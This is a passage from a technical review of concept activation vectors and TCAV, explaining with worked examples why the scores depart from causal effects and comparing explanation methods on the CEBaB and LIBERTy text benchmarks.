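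5. Repeat the test with controls labelled from another source, preferably by experts whose labels neither model has learned from.
6. Run TCAV and any other method on the same controls, with concept examples chosen independently of the controls' labels.
7. Train at least 19 null classifiers, and preferably many more, for each network design. Run every method on them, and compare standardised margins instead of counting significant effects.
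8. Retrain the audited classifiers with several seeds if the claim is about more than one network, and use a second dataset if it is about more than one source of images.
9. Estimate how much of each effect comes from unintended changes to other concepts before using it as a reference.

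## Why TCAV scores depart from causal effects

TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 in a bar classifier that ignored it, and ranked arched eyebrows first in another test although adding them almost never changed a prediction. One version of TCAV also missed the target in 5 of the 16 melanoma controls. To compute a score, a user picks a direction at a single layer, takes a tiny step along it, and counts the signs of the resulting changes in the output, relying on a small sample of example images. Any of these choices can make the score differ from the causal effect, and fixing one usually leaves the others in place.

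### The direction

Suppose that a layer has only two activations. Let c be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let d be an unrelated signal, such as background brightness, that varies around zero. The activations are

(c + d, d)

and the class logit is the first activation plus twice the second, which comes to c + 3d. Switching the concept from absent to present therefore raises the logit by 2 in every image.

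A linear classifier detects the concept best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels out d. Its CAV therefore points along (1, −1). The gradient of the logit is (1, 2), so the directional derivative is 1 − 2 = −1 in every image, and the TCAV score is 0. (Scaling the CAV to length one changes the derivative to −0.71 but leaves the score at 0.) A reader would conclude from this score that the concept always opposes the class, although it always helps.

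The classifier recovers c exactly by subtracting the activations. But a step of size ε along its direction raises c by 2ε and also lowers the unrelated signal, d, by ε. The logit therefore gains 2ε from the concept and loses 3ε from d.

Subtracting class means avoids this. The average activations are (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, since d averages out. The difference is (2, 0), and the derivative along it is 2, which has the right sign and, in this case, the right size.

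Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that many CAVs have this fault. They borrow a distinction from brain imaging between a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from noisy measurements, and a pattern, the way the signal shows up in those measurements. A classifier learns a filter, but TCAV needs a pattern. Their pattern-based CAV is

pattern CAV = covariance of the activations with the concept label / variance of the label

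For a concept that is either present or absent, it points in the same direction as the difference of class means.

They also test the two methods on networks. For pairs of images with and without a concept, they take the difference in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the classifier's CAV, although the classifier separated the images better.

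Another test used cartoon birds in ten classes. One part defined each class, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for these parts, while classifier CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Most of the classifiers used to find CAVs were over 90% accurate on new images, so high accuracy does not guarantee a good direction.

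In the bird test, Pahde and colleagues report the score's distance from 0.5 regardless of sign, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1. This is a weakness because the classifier CAV in the two-activation example would get the best possible result despite pointing the wrong way.

Pattern CAVs have a different fault. Let the activations now be (c, s), where c stands for a car and s for a bicycle, each 1 if present and −1 if absent. The BICYCLE logit is 3s, so cars have no effect on it. As in the invented street photographs, s equals c in 90% of the example images.

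The average activations are (1, 0.8) with cars and (−1, −0.8) without them, so the difference of means is (2, 1.6). The gradient is (0, 3), so the derivative along this difference is 4.8 and cars get a TCAV score of 1. A classifier separates the images perfectly using only the first activation, so its CAV is (1, 0) and the derivative is exactly zero. The classifier's derivative is correct this time, although the usual count of positive derivatives gives a score of 0.

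However, penalising large weights can undo its success. Ridge regression, a linear fit with such a penalty, spreads some of the weight onto the bicycle activation. With a penalty equal to a tenth of each activation's variance, the CAV points along (1, 0.17), and the score rises from 0 to 1. A stronger penalty moves the CAV closer to the difference of means. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two nearly coincide when the penalty is strong and the numbers of concept images and other images are equal.

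Noise has a similar effect. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the car activation, an unpenalised linear fit gives the bicycle activation more than twice as much weight as the car activation. In the melanoma example, regression attributed some of pigmentation's influence to veil for the same reason.

Neither way of computing a CAV is reliable in general. A classifier may subtract signals unrelated to the concept, while a difference of means includes every signal correlated with it. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise does not bias the pattern CAV, but only when the noise is independent of the concept label, and they leave correlated concepts to future work.

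### Entangled concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a CAV entangled if it represents another concept as well as the one it is named after. To study this, they built Elements, a program that draws images of simple objects, each with its own colour, shape and texture. They trained one network on images in which every combination was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red.

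One of the classes was "striped triangles". In the network trained on all combinations, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the other network, "red" also had high scores, although the class was not defined by colour.

The network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the test set of 5,000. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red. But when only triangles are red, red is a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle, so a network that relied on it a little would make no extra mistakes. The program could easily recolour the objects, which would give the exact effect of colour.

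The example images may explain the high score. Those for "red" show only red triangles, the only red objects in the dataset. Neither a classifier nor a difference of means could separate colour from shape using these images. Adding red squares and circles might have helped, although the network had not been trained on any.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between CAVs. When red and triangles appeared only together, the similarity between their CAVs was almost as high as that of a concept with itself. The CAVs of different colours often had negative similarities, so moving towards red also meant moving away from blue and green. This check can only reveal entanglement with concepts the user thought to include.

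Computing the CAV both ways is an easy additional check. If the scores disagree, as in both worked examples, at least one direction is misleading, though the disagreement does not show which.

Balancing the example images fixes the error in the car example. If half the images with cars and half of those without contain bicycles, the difference of means is (2, 0) and the derivative is zero. One can also compute the difference of means separately for images with bicycles and images without, then average the two differences. Like backdoor adjustment, this corrects only for labelled concepts.

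Using pairs of images that differ only in the concept fixes the problem in both worked examples. But anyone who has such pairs can measure the concept's effect directly by running the network on them, without a CAV.

### A tiny step and a large change

Even along the right direction, the derivative describes an infinitesimal step, whereas painting out a zebra's stripes is a large change. The two give the same answer if the logit responds in a straight line, but a network's response may level off. Suppose that one activation, a, is 0 without stripes and 8 in a typical zebra photograph, and that

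logit = 6(1 − e^(−a))

Removing the stripes lowers the logit by 6.0, but the derivative at a = 8 is only 0.002. The response has saturated, so adding more stripes would barely raise the logit.

Counting signs offers some protection, because 0.002 is still positive and a perfect CAV would score 1. But a slight tilt in the CAV can reverse the sign. Suppose the CAV is (0.995, −0.1), where the second activation is an unrelated feature that adds 0.5 to the logit per unit. The derivative is then 0.995 × 0.002 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.048, so these photographs count as negative for stripes. Saturation therefore makes errors in the direction more harmful, because it leaves little signal to outweigh them. If the response levels off completely, the derivative is zero and even a perfect CAV scores 0.

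Even without any tilt, the derivative can have the opposite sign from the causal effect if the logit rises and then falls as a increases. For example, if the logit is 4a − a², and a is 0 when the concept is absent and 3 when it is present, the concept raises the logit from 0 to 3, but the derivative at a = 3 is 4 − 6 = −2.

Plotting the logit along the CAV can reveal both problems. One starts from the activations of a class image and moves them back along the CAV in small steps, recording the logit at each step, until they resemble the activations of images without the concept. A flat stretch near the starting point indicates saturation.

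The usual fix is to average the gradient along such a path, as Captum's tutorial does. In the zebra example, the average over the path from 0 to 8 is 0.75 per unit, and multiplying by the distance of 8 recovers the full effect of 6.0. This works only if the path resembles the change that removing the concept makes to the activations. A long straight step can also lead to activations that no image would produce. For that reason, Nicolson and colleagues, who move activations along CAVs for a different purpose, typically keep each step to 1% of the average size of the activations.

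### Counting signs

If a logit contains the term 0.001c, switching the concept c from −1 to 1 raises the logit by 0.002. If the term is 10c, the logit rises by 20. In both cases the derivative along the concept is positive for every image, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1 and rank equally, although one effect is 10,000 times the other.

This is easy to detect, because TCAV computes the sizes of the derivatives before counting how many are positive. The simplest fix is to report the average derivative. Keeping the CAV's original length also helps, since a unit step along a CAV may be far larger or smaller than the change the concept normally makes. With the full difference of means, the first worked example gives 2, which equals the effect on the logit. The car example gives 4.8, so keeping the size does not correct for confounding.

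α-TCAV, the smooth version of the count proposed by Schnoor and colleagues in 2026, at first seems to solve the problem too. It replaces each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(αS)

where S is the directional derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A large α gives back the ordinary count, and a small one pulls every vote towards 0.5. With α fixed at 1, derivatives of 0.001 and 10 would give votes of about 0.5004 and 1.

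For whole classes, though, Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each image's derivative by its own standard deviation across possible CAVs:

vote = Φ(κ · S / τ)

Here τ is that standard deviation and κ is a constant. Multiplying the logit by 10,000 multiplies both S and τ by 10,000, so the vote stays the same, and 0.001c and 10c tie again. With κ = 1, the vote estimates the probability that the derivative is positive, given the uncertainty in the CAV. This estimate is useful, but it reflects how certain the sign is and is a poor measure of how strongly the concept affects the output.

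### The layer

If only average pooling and a linear step follow the chosen layer, as in some of the melanoma networks, a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. The score is 1 if w · v is positive, where w is the list of weights for the class and v is the CAV, so it does not depend on the class images.

If the CAV is a difference of means, the result is even more limited:

w · (mean activation of concept images − mean activation of other images) = mean logit of concept images − mean logit of other images

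The score is 1 exactly when the concept images have a higher average class logit than the comparison images. It therefore gives only the sign of the conditional difference (ConExp) calculated on the example images. This is why the 4.8 in the car example equals the difference in average logit between images with and without cars. Goyal and colleagues' remark that TCAV relies purely on correlations is too harsh in general, but it is accurate for this combination of layer and CAV.

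Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers because TCAV needs derivatives that vary between images. *E-TCAV* instead takes the shortcut of using the difference of means at the penultimate layer as a stand-in for the last few layers, so it doesn't need to run the class images through the network. In tests on three image networks, this cut computing time by 13–32%.

To justify the substitution, *E-TCAV* measures the agreement between layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference in their scores. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one. Some of this agreement follows from the algebra. The last block of a ResNet-50 comes directly before pooling, so its difference of means must give the same sign as the penultimate layer's when both use the same example images.

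Agreement was much lower in some cases. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, agreement fell from 1.00 at the last block to 0.66 one block earlier and 0.24 three blocks before that. Classifier CAVs agreed better on ImageNet, and *E-TCAV* recommends them for such cases.

Nicolson and colleagues found outright contradictions between layers. In one network trained on Elements, "cross" appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to oppose it at the next, even though shape classifiers were over 93% accurate at each layer. To measure how common this is, they take p, the share of layers whose score is above neutral, and calculate

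consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

which is 1 if all layers agree on the sign and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and for 14% in ImageNet.

Some disagreement between CAVs in different layers is unavoidable because the layers between them are not linear. Many networks replace negative values with zero between one layer and the next. If a step adds 2 to a value before that point, the output doesn't change for a value of −3, rises by 1 for a value of −1, and rises by 2 for a value of 1. No single step in the later layer therefore matches the earlier step for all images. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match requires the layers in between to compute a linear function, possibly plus a periodic function whose period is the earlier CAV, which is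 unlikely in a real network.

An edit to the input has one effect on the logit, whichever layer the user examines. If two layers give scores on opposite sides of neutral, at least one must have the wrong sign. Computing scores at several layers is therefore a good way to expose errors, but it doesn't show how to correct them, because the majority may be wrong and the same example images can confound the scores at every layer.

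### The sample of images

A different set of random images gives a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirm this for image, tabular and text data and for models that combine images with text. The TCAV score often stays variable because of borderline images, but if the scores of s independent CAVs are averaged, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/s. They therefore recommend using several CAVs, each with a modest number of random images, to get stable scores. They recommend using a difference of means with as many images as possible to get stable directions.

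The number of example images also affects the value that the score settles on. Schnoor and colleagues model the derivative for one image as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is now the total number of example images. The chance of a positive sign is then Φ(√N μ/σ). If μ is a tenth of σ, this chance is 0.69 with 25 examples and 0.98 with 400. The same concept in the same network therefore looks weak with 25 examples and very strong with 400, although its causal effect is unchanged. Averaging over sixteen CAVs with 25 examples each would give a more stable score than a single one, but the average would still settle around 0.69.

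With one setting, α-TCAV uses a single CAV trained on all the examples to reproduce the average of several CAVs, with no more variance and often less. When Schnoor and colleagues tested this setting on photographs of birds, with ten attributes and ten species, it ranked the concepts almost exactly as averaging did. The setting that gives probabilities also ranked them nearly as ordinary TCAV did. These results suggest that if confounding has put a concept such as arched eyebrows at the top of a list, smoothing is unlikely to change its rank.

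Both the choice and the number of comparison images matter. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call the choice rather arbitrary. They show how harmful it could be in the worst case by manipulating a CAV in a ResNet-18 to push the derivatives for three image classes towards signs picked in advance.

Ordinary choices, such as which comparison images to use, can also cause problems. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions. With random lesion images for comparison, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. They shared comparison images, so both may largely have represented the difference between those images and the rest.

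A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. In the same study, the CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate, but the CAV remained lopsided. An effect measured by adding dark borders on all sides would not be a fair reference for such a CAV.

To detect these problems, a user can repeat the analysis with comparison images from a different source, because a new random draw from the same source would have the same bias.

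### Stable scores and correct scores

More data would make the scores in both worked examples stable, but they would still be wrong. The classifier in the first example would converge to (1, −1) and give a score of 0 every time, and the difference of means for cars would converge to (2, 1.6) and give a score of 1 every time.

*E-TCAV* may contain a real case. It reports that computing CAVs from a difference of means instead of a classifier reduced the average standard deviation of the scores in 11 of 13 comparisons, for example from 0.27 to 0.11 for a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions. To check that the new CAVs point in the right direction, it uses celebrity photographs, in which about 99% of blond people wear no necktie. A network that recognises hair colour might have learned to treat a tie as a sign that someone is not blond. With these CAVs, "necktie" scored 1.000 for the class "not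 blond" at all 15 layers tested, with a standard deviation of zero.

That is very stable, but the ground truth is a correlation in the photographs. The example images with neckties presumably show mostly men, so the CAV may contain everything that distinguishes men from women in this collection. A network that ignored ties and relied on short hair or beards could get the same score. Editing the ties out would show whether the network uses them.

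In the bird experiments, Schnoor and colleagues separate the two kinds of error more carefully by comparing scores with two reference directions. One is computed from all the images together, and the other averages the differences within each species to reduce the influence of the species mix. The two references sometimes gave very different results. For some smoothed scores, the error against the within-species reference even grew slightly with sample size, because less random error was left to mask the systematic difference. Schnoor and colleagues note that agreement with a reference CAV does not establish a causal effect, and that smoothing cannot remove confounding.

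None of these six papers directly compares TCAV scores with the change in a network's output when someone changes the concept in the input. Pahde and colleagues come closest. They trained networks on skin photographs in which only melanomas carried a timestamp, and on hand X-rays in which only one age group contained artificially brightened images. They measured accuracy with and without the artefact in every test image. They also computed TCAV scores along the true direction, the difference in activations between the two versions of each image. Their results for the networks before any attempt to remove the shortcut allow a rough comparison.

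| Network | Artefact | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Fall | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
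| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Spearman's correlation between the last two columns is 0.02 across the eight networks. It is −0.6 for the timestamp and 0.8 for brightness, but each of these figures comes from only four networks, too few to be reliable. In the most striking case, adding a timestamp lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 for skin photographs by 34 percentage points, yet the network's TCAV score was almost neutral.

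A fall in accuracy measures an effect crudely and covers all classes, while a TCAV score concerns only one. Still, confounded example images cannot explain this mismatch, because each direction came from an exact pair of images. A pattern CAV is at best an estimate of that direction, so a better CAV may not be enough to make the score follow the effect.

The same experiments show that a better direction can be useful for other purposes. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, to make them ignore the artefact. For the VGG16 with timestamps, accuracy on the stamped images rose from 0.28 to 0.69 with a pattern CAV, but only to 0.36 with a CAV from a support vector machine, the usual classifier. For the vision transformer, the best classifier CAV did about as well as the pattern CAV, and neither improved accuracy by more than 0.06.

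## Reference effects for text classifiers

A researcher usually has to trust a generator or an editor to produce a counterfactual photograph, but there are two other ways to produce counterfactual text. A person can rewrite a passage to change one concept, for example by turning a review's praise of the food into a complaint. A language model can also write passages from a stated causal model, so the researcher knows the equations and the noise behind every text.

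CEBaB, the benchmark that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, uses human rewriting, while LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, uses causal models. Of the methods tested on both, the best on one benchmark is the worst on the other.

### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews, and each rewrite changed one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. The workers made the comment on that concept positive or negative, or removed it ("unknown"), and left the rest alone. This gave 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five rated it overall from one to five stars.

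In the paper's toy example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and gets four stars. When the review is rewritten to call the lobster terrible, it gets two. Suppose a classifier's probabilities for one to five stars are (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for the original and (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) for the rewrite. The reference effect of making the food bad is the second set of probabilities minus the first, (0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.2).

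In 99% of the edits, a majority of labels matched the change the workers were asked to make. But some edits also changed other things. One pair in a random sample was supposed to differ only in ambiance, but one version began "We hated our afternoon" and the other "We loved our afternoon". Most workers labelled the ambiance negative in the first and unknown in the second, so the pair counts as the removal of a complaint about ambiance. The rating rose from one star to five, but the edit had changed the reviewer's whole opinion.

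People also make the same change in different ways. In 176 cases, two rewrites had the same original and the same goal. Their ratings mostly differed by no more than one star, but one star is more than the average effect of the noise concept, since changing it from negative to positive raised ratings by only 0.72 stars. These differences matter less when effects are averaged over many pairs.

The reference must come from the classifier's outputs, not the human ratings. Changing a concept from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars for food, 0.98 for service and 0.93 for ambiance. For a BERT language model fine-tuned to predict the ratings, the increases were 1.90, 1.42 and 1.27. This classifier gives service and ambiance more weight than people do, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

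### A simple baseline

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a baseline called Approx. To estimate the effect of bad lobster, Approx finds another review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise, and uses the classifier's output on that review. The six methods were:

- ConExp, which compares average outputs without any intervention.
- S-Learner, which fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four concepts, then changes one of them.
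- TCAV, which here gives the directional derivative for each star rating.
- ConceptSHAP, which measures how much a concept's CAV adds to the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts.
- INLP, which removes every direction that lets a linear classifier detect the concept, and records how the output changes.
- CausaLM, which retrains the language model to forget the concept but keep a correlated one, and compares the outputs.

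The table gives their errors for the BERT classifier. Random guessing here means subtracting one random list of probabilities from another.

| Method | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ConExp | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
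| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random guessing | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

No method beats Approx on the average of the three distances, although S-Learner has the lowest L2 distance and INLP the lowest cosine distance. TCAV does no better than random guessing.

The baseline is simple, but it uses more information than most of the other methods. Approx and S-Learner use the concept's old and new values and the values of the other three concepts, which a separate classifier predicts. ConExp uses only the old and new values. The other four methods don't take into account which change the worker made.

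### Whether the test was fair to TCAV

An ordinary TCAV score describes a whole class, so it can't predict what an edit does to one review. Abraham and colleagues used the derivatives instead. They passed each one through the tanh function to bring it between −1 and 1, the same range as the reference, which is a difference between probabilities.

The adaptation put TCAV at a disadvantage in several ways. The CAV for food separates reviews that mention food from reviews that don't, so praise and complaints about food are on the same side. A step along the CAV means roughly "more about food", while many of the edits change the review's opinion of the food from good to bad or the reverse.

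TCAV's output also doesn't depend on which change the worker made. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), an early follow-up that reproduces results from this comparison, describes the results as averages over all directions of change. Reversing an edit flips the sign of every number in the true effect. If TCAV's output is much the same for both versions of the review, a cosine distance of 0.7 in one direction becomes about 1.3 in the other, and the average is about 1. Across four classifiers and three versions of the rating task, TCAV's cosine distance was always between 0.99 and 1.02. Any method that ignores the direction of the change would average about 1, however much it revealed about the classifier.

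INLP avoids this problem for BERT without being given the direction, because it estimates the effect of removing a comment. Removing praise lowers the rating and removing a complaint raises it, so its estimate often has the right sign even when the worker reversed the comment instead of removing it.

TCAV's outputs also seem to have been far too small. If a method always predicted no change, its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the length of the true effect. For TCAV on BERT, the two are nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.78, so its predictions were probably close to zero. Such small predictions can even score better than larger ones. For a GPT-2 classifier, TCAV has a lower L2 distance than Approx (0.68 against 0.72), presumably because the error of a near-zero prediction is never much larger than the true effect.

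A fairer comparison would train the CAV on positive against negative comments, reverse the sign when the edit goes the other way, and compare ranks instead of sizes. CEBaB has the labels for this. The existing result is good evidence that raw derivatives along these CAVs poorly predict the effect of an edit, but weak evidence about whether TCAV would correctly rank food above noise.

### Texts written from a causal model

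Toker and colleagues built three datasets. In the first, a personnel officer interviews a nurse, and the classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. In the second, patients describe their symptoms on a medical forum, and the classifier chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The third contains job applicants' personal statements, which the classifier sorts into three levels of quality. The texts average more than 300 words.

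Each dataset has a causal model with seven or eight concepts besides the one that the classifier predicts. For the nurses, one equation is

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

where gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is a code from 0 to 3, and the result is kept between 0 and 3. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. A man with race code 0 and noise of 0.7 gets 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry.

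GPT-4o then writes the interview from the full list of concept values, a persona (a few invented facts about the nurse), and a template for the conversation. The persona and template provide variety, because GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, a setting meant to make it produce the same text for the same prompt.

To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Keep the noise, the persona and the template of the original.
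2. Change the concept, for example from man to woman.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it. The department becomes 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the nurse now works in intensive care.
4. Have GPT-4o write a new interview from the updated values.

The resulting reference effect is a total effect because it includes the change of department. In one of the published examples, a man in psychiatry becomes a woman in intensive care.

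The equations don't have to describe real hospitals, since the benchmark measures what the classifier does with the texts. GPT-4o rewrites the whole interview, so incidental details that the equations don't determine also change. In the example, the man is called James and first trained for a higher licence than the one he holds, while the woman has no name and chose her licence to start work quickly. In another published pair, raising an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium also adds that she has led teams, which might well make a classifier of job applicants rate her higher.

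Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the texts, so by their definition any such response is part of the effect. They call the counterfactuals "silver" because the texts are synthetic. Thirteen annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both. The annotators found 94.2% of the concept values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. If a text doesn't convey a value, changing that value may have little effect for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

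### Eight methods on LIBERTy

Three of the five classifiers, DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, were each fine-tuned on 1,500 texts. The other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, received only instructions. Five of the eight explanation methods use matching. They find existing texts that have the new value of the concept and are otherwise similar to the original, then average the classifier's outputs on the three best matches. To measure similarity, Approx compares predicted concept values, ConVecs compares the predicted probabilities of those values, and the other three methods compare a language model's representations of the texts.

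In a sixth method, another language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, edits the text. LEACE removes linear information about the concept from the classifier's representations, much as INLP does. The last method is ConceptSHAP with CAVs computed as in TCAV.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Concept pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 87% |
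| Matching, ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Matching, Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 79% |
| Matching, sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 67% |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 58% |
| LEACE (disease texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 62% |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | – | – | 42% |

*The first two columns of figures average over all the classifiers tested. The last column pools the overall concept rankings for the three fine-tuned classifiers, because ConceptSHAP was tested only on those.*

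The best method matches texts using a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned on the classifier's task. Its advantage over other methods depends partly on how closely the encoder resembles the classifier. Its error distance was 0.16 when the classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 when the classifier was GPT-4o.

ConceptSHAP put 88 of 210 pairs of concepts in the right order, fewer than the 105 expected from guessing. The pairs come from only nine rankings, so the shortfall could be chance, but there is no sign that the method ranked concepts usefully. A CAV needs examples without the concept, and these don't exist for a concept like a nurse's gender. Toker and colleagues left LEACE out of two datasets for a similar reason. This may have hurt ConceptSHAP on some datasets, but it did worst on the disease texts, where a symptom can be absent, with 21 of 63 pairs in order.

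LIBERTy tests CAVs as part of ConceptSHAP. It doesn't test TCAV scores, because ConceptSHAP never uses TCAV's derivatives. CEBaB tests only an adapted version of TCAV.

LIBERTy also lets researchers compare each classifier with the equations. Gender's effect, measured as the sum of the absolute changes over the three levels of violence, is 1.27 in the equations, 1.31 on the Qwen classifier, 0.59 on GPT-4o and 0.23 on Llama. An explanation that gave gender a large effect on Llama would therefore be wrong, even though it would match the equations.

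Toker and colleagues suggest that post-training has made GPT-4o and Llama less sensitive to demographic concepts. The figures for nurses fit this only partly. Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including department, which is not demographic, and GPT-4o's response to race was stronger than the effect in the equations.

### Why the ranking reversed

Gat and colleagues had tested several of the same methods on CEBaB, with five classifiers and the same three distances.

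| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.28–0.32 | 0.55 |
| Matching, Approx | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Matching, sentence similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The three methods in the middle keep their order, but the first and the last swap positions. On CEBaB, the fine-tuned encoder did no better than picking a review at random from those with the new value. Both had an error of 0.66. The best matching method, an encoder trained partly on counterfactuals from ChatGPT, still had an error of 0.52. Toker and colleagues didn't test that encoder.

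Their explanation is that CEBaB rewards methods that imitate human editing. Its references are short reviews that people changed slightly, and a language model asked for a counterfactual makes much the same kind of edit. LIBERTy's references come from a causal model that the editing model has never seen, but that also produced the texts available for matching. They conclude that comparing a method's output with human rewrites tests how well the method mimics human editing, not whether it finds causal effects.

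Another experiment by Gat and colleagues fits the first part of this account. They built a second benchmark, about people's positions on topics such as abortion, and used edits by GPT-4 as the reference. CEBaB's reference also came from editing, and the results on the two benchmarks resembled each other.

But LIBERTy may also reward resemblance to GPT-4o's writing, because the texts available for matching share GPT-4o's style and LIBERTy's templates with the reference texts. The two comparisons also differ in text length, classifiers, editing models and number of matches.

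The error in generated counterfactuals can't be mainly because the editing model estimated an isolated effect where LIBERTy's reference is a total one. In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms don't influence any other symptom, so the two effects are the same for them. Yet generated counterfactuals had their highest error on that dataset, 0.67, compared with 0.47 on the nurse dataset, where one concept often changes others.

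The wording of the instructions made little difference either. Toker and colleagues tried four versions on the personal statements. The version that told Gemini to keep everything else unchanged had an error of 0.59, and the other three were between 0.54 and 0.57. They describe the version from the main experiments as the best, although two others scored slightly better.

One result suggests that rewriting whole texts is part of the reason. For Llama on the disease texts, the order-faithfulness of generated counterfactuals was only 0.10. Gemini's small edits probably often left Llama's output unchanged, which counts as a failure whenever the reference effects differ. A method is unlikely to get nine orders in ten backwards. If unchanged outputs do explain the low score, the new texts from GPT-4o changed the output in cases where a small edit did not.

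The incidental changes could be responsible, or Gemini may have changed the symptoms too little. A sham rewrite would help separate these possibilities, as it does for edited images. Regenerating a text from the same prompt should produce the same text, so the sham would need a trivial change to the prompt, such as listing the symptoms in a different order. Asking people to edit a sample of the LIBERTy texts would be a more direct test.

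### Two references for one classifier

Human rewrites do measure a causal effect, so the claim that they don't goes too far. Someone who rewrites a sentence about the food intervenes on the text, and the classifier's response to the new sentence is an effect of that intervention. It may differ from the effect of a worse dinner, which might have led the reviewer to write a different review. LIBERTy's counterfactuals come closer to measuring the effect of a worse dinner, but in a world that its equations and GPT-4o define.

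So neither effect is the ground truth for classifiers in general. An applicant deciding whether to cut a sentence from a personal statement needs to know the effect of an edit. A regulator interested in the total effect of an applicant's background needs a causal model with realistic equations, whereas LIBERTy's equations need not be realistic. Anyone claiming that one explanation method is more faithful than another should state which process produced the counterfactuals, because here the choice of process determined which method was judged more faithful.

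Other work from 2026 has used the two benchmarks mainly as collections of text. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses CEBaB's reviews and concept labels but recalculates the overall ratings, because its method needs a fixed rule that links concepts to ratings.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses LIBERTy's disease texts to map how a language model gets from symptoms to a diagnosis. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on LIBERTy. The language model rewrites each text repeatedly, trying to change one concept at a time, and also judges the rewrites. The method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did.

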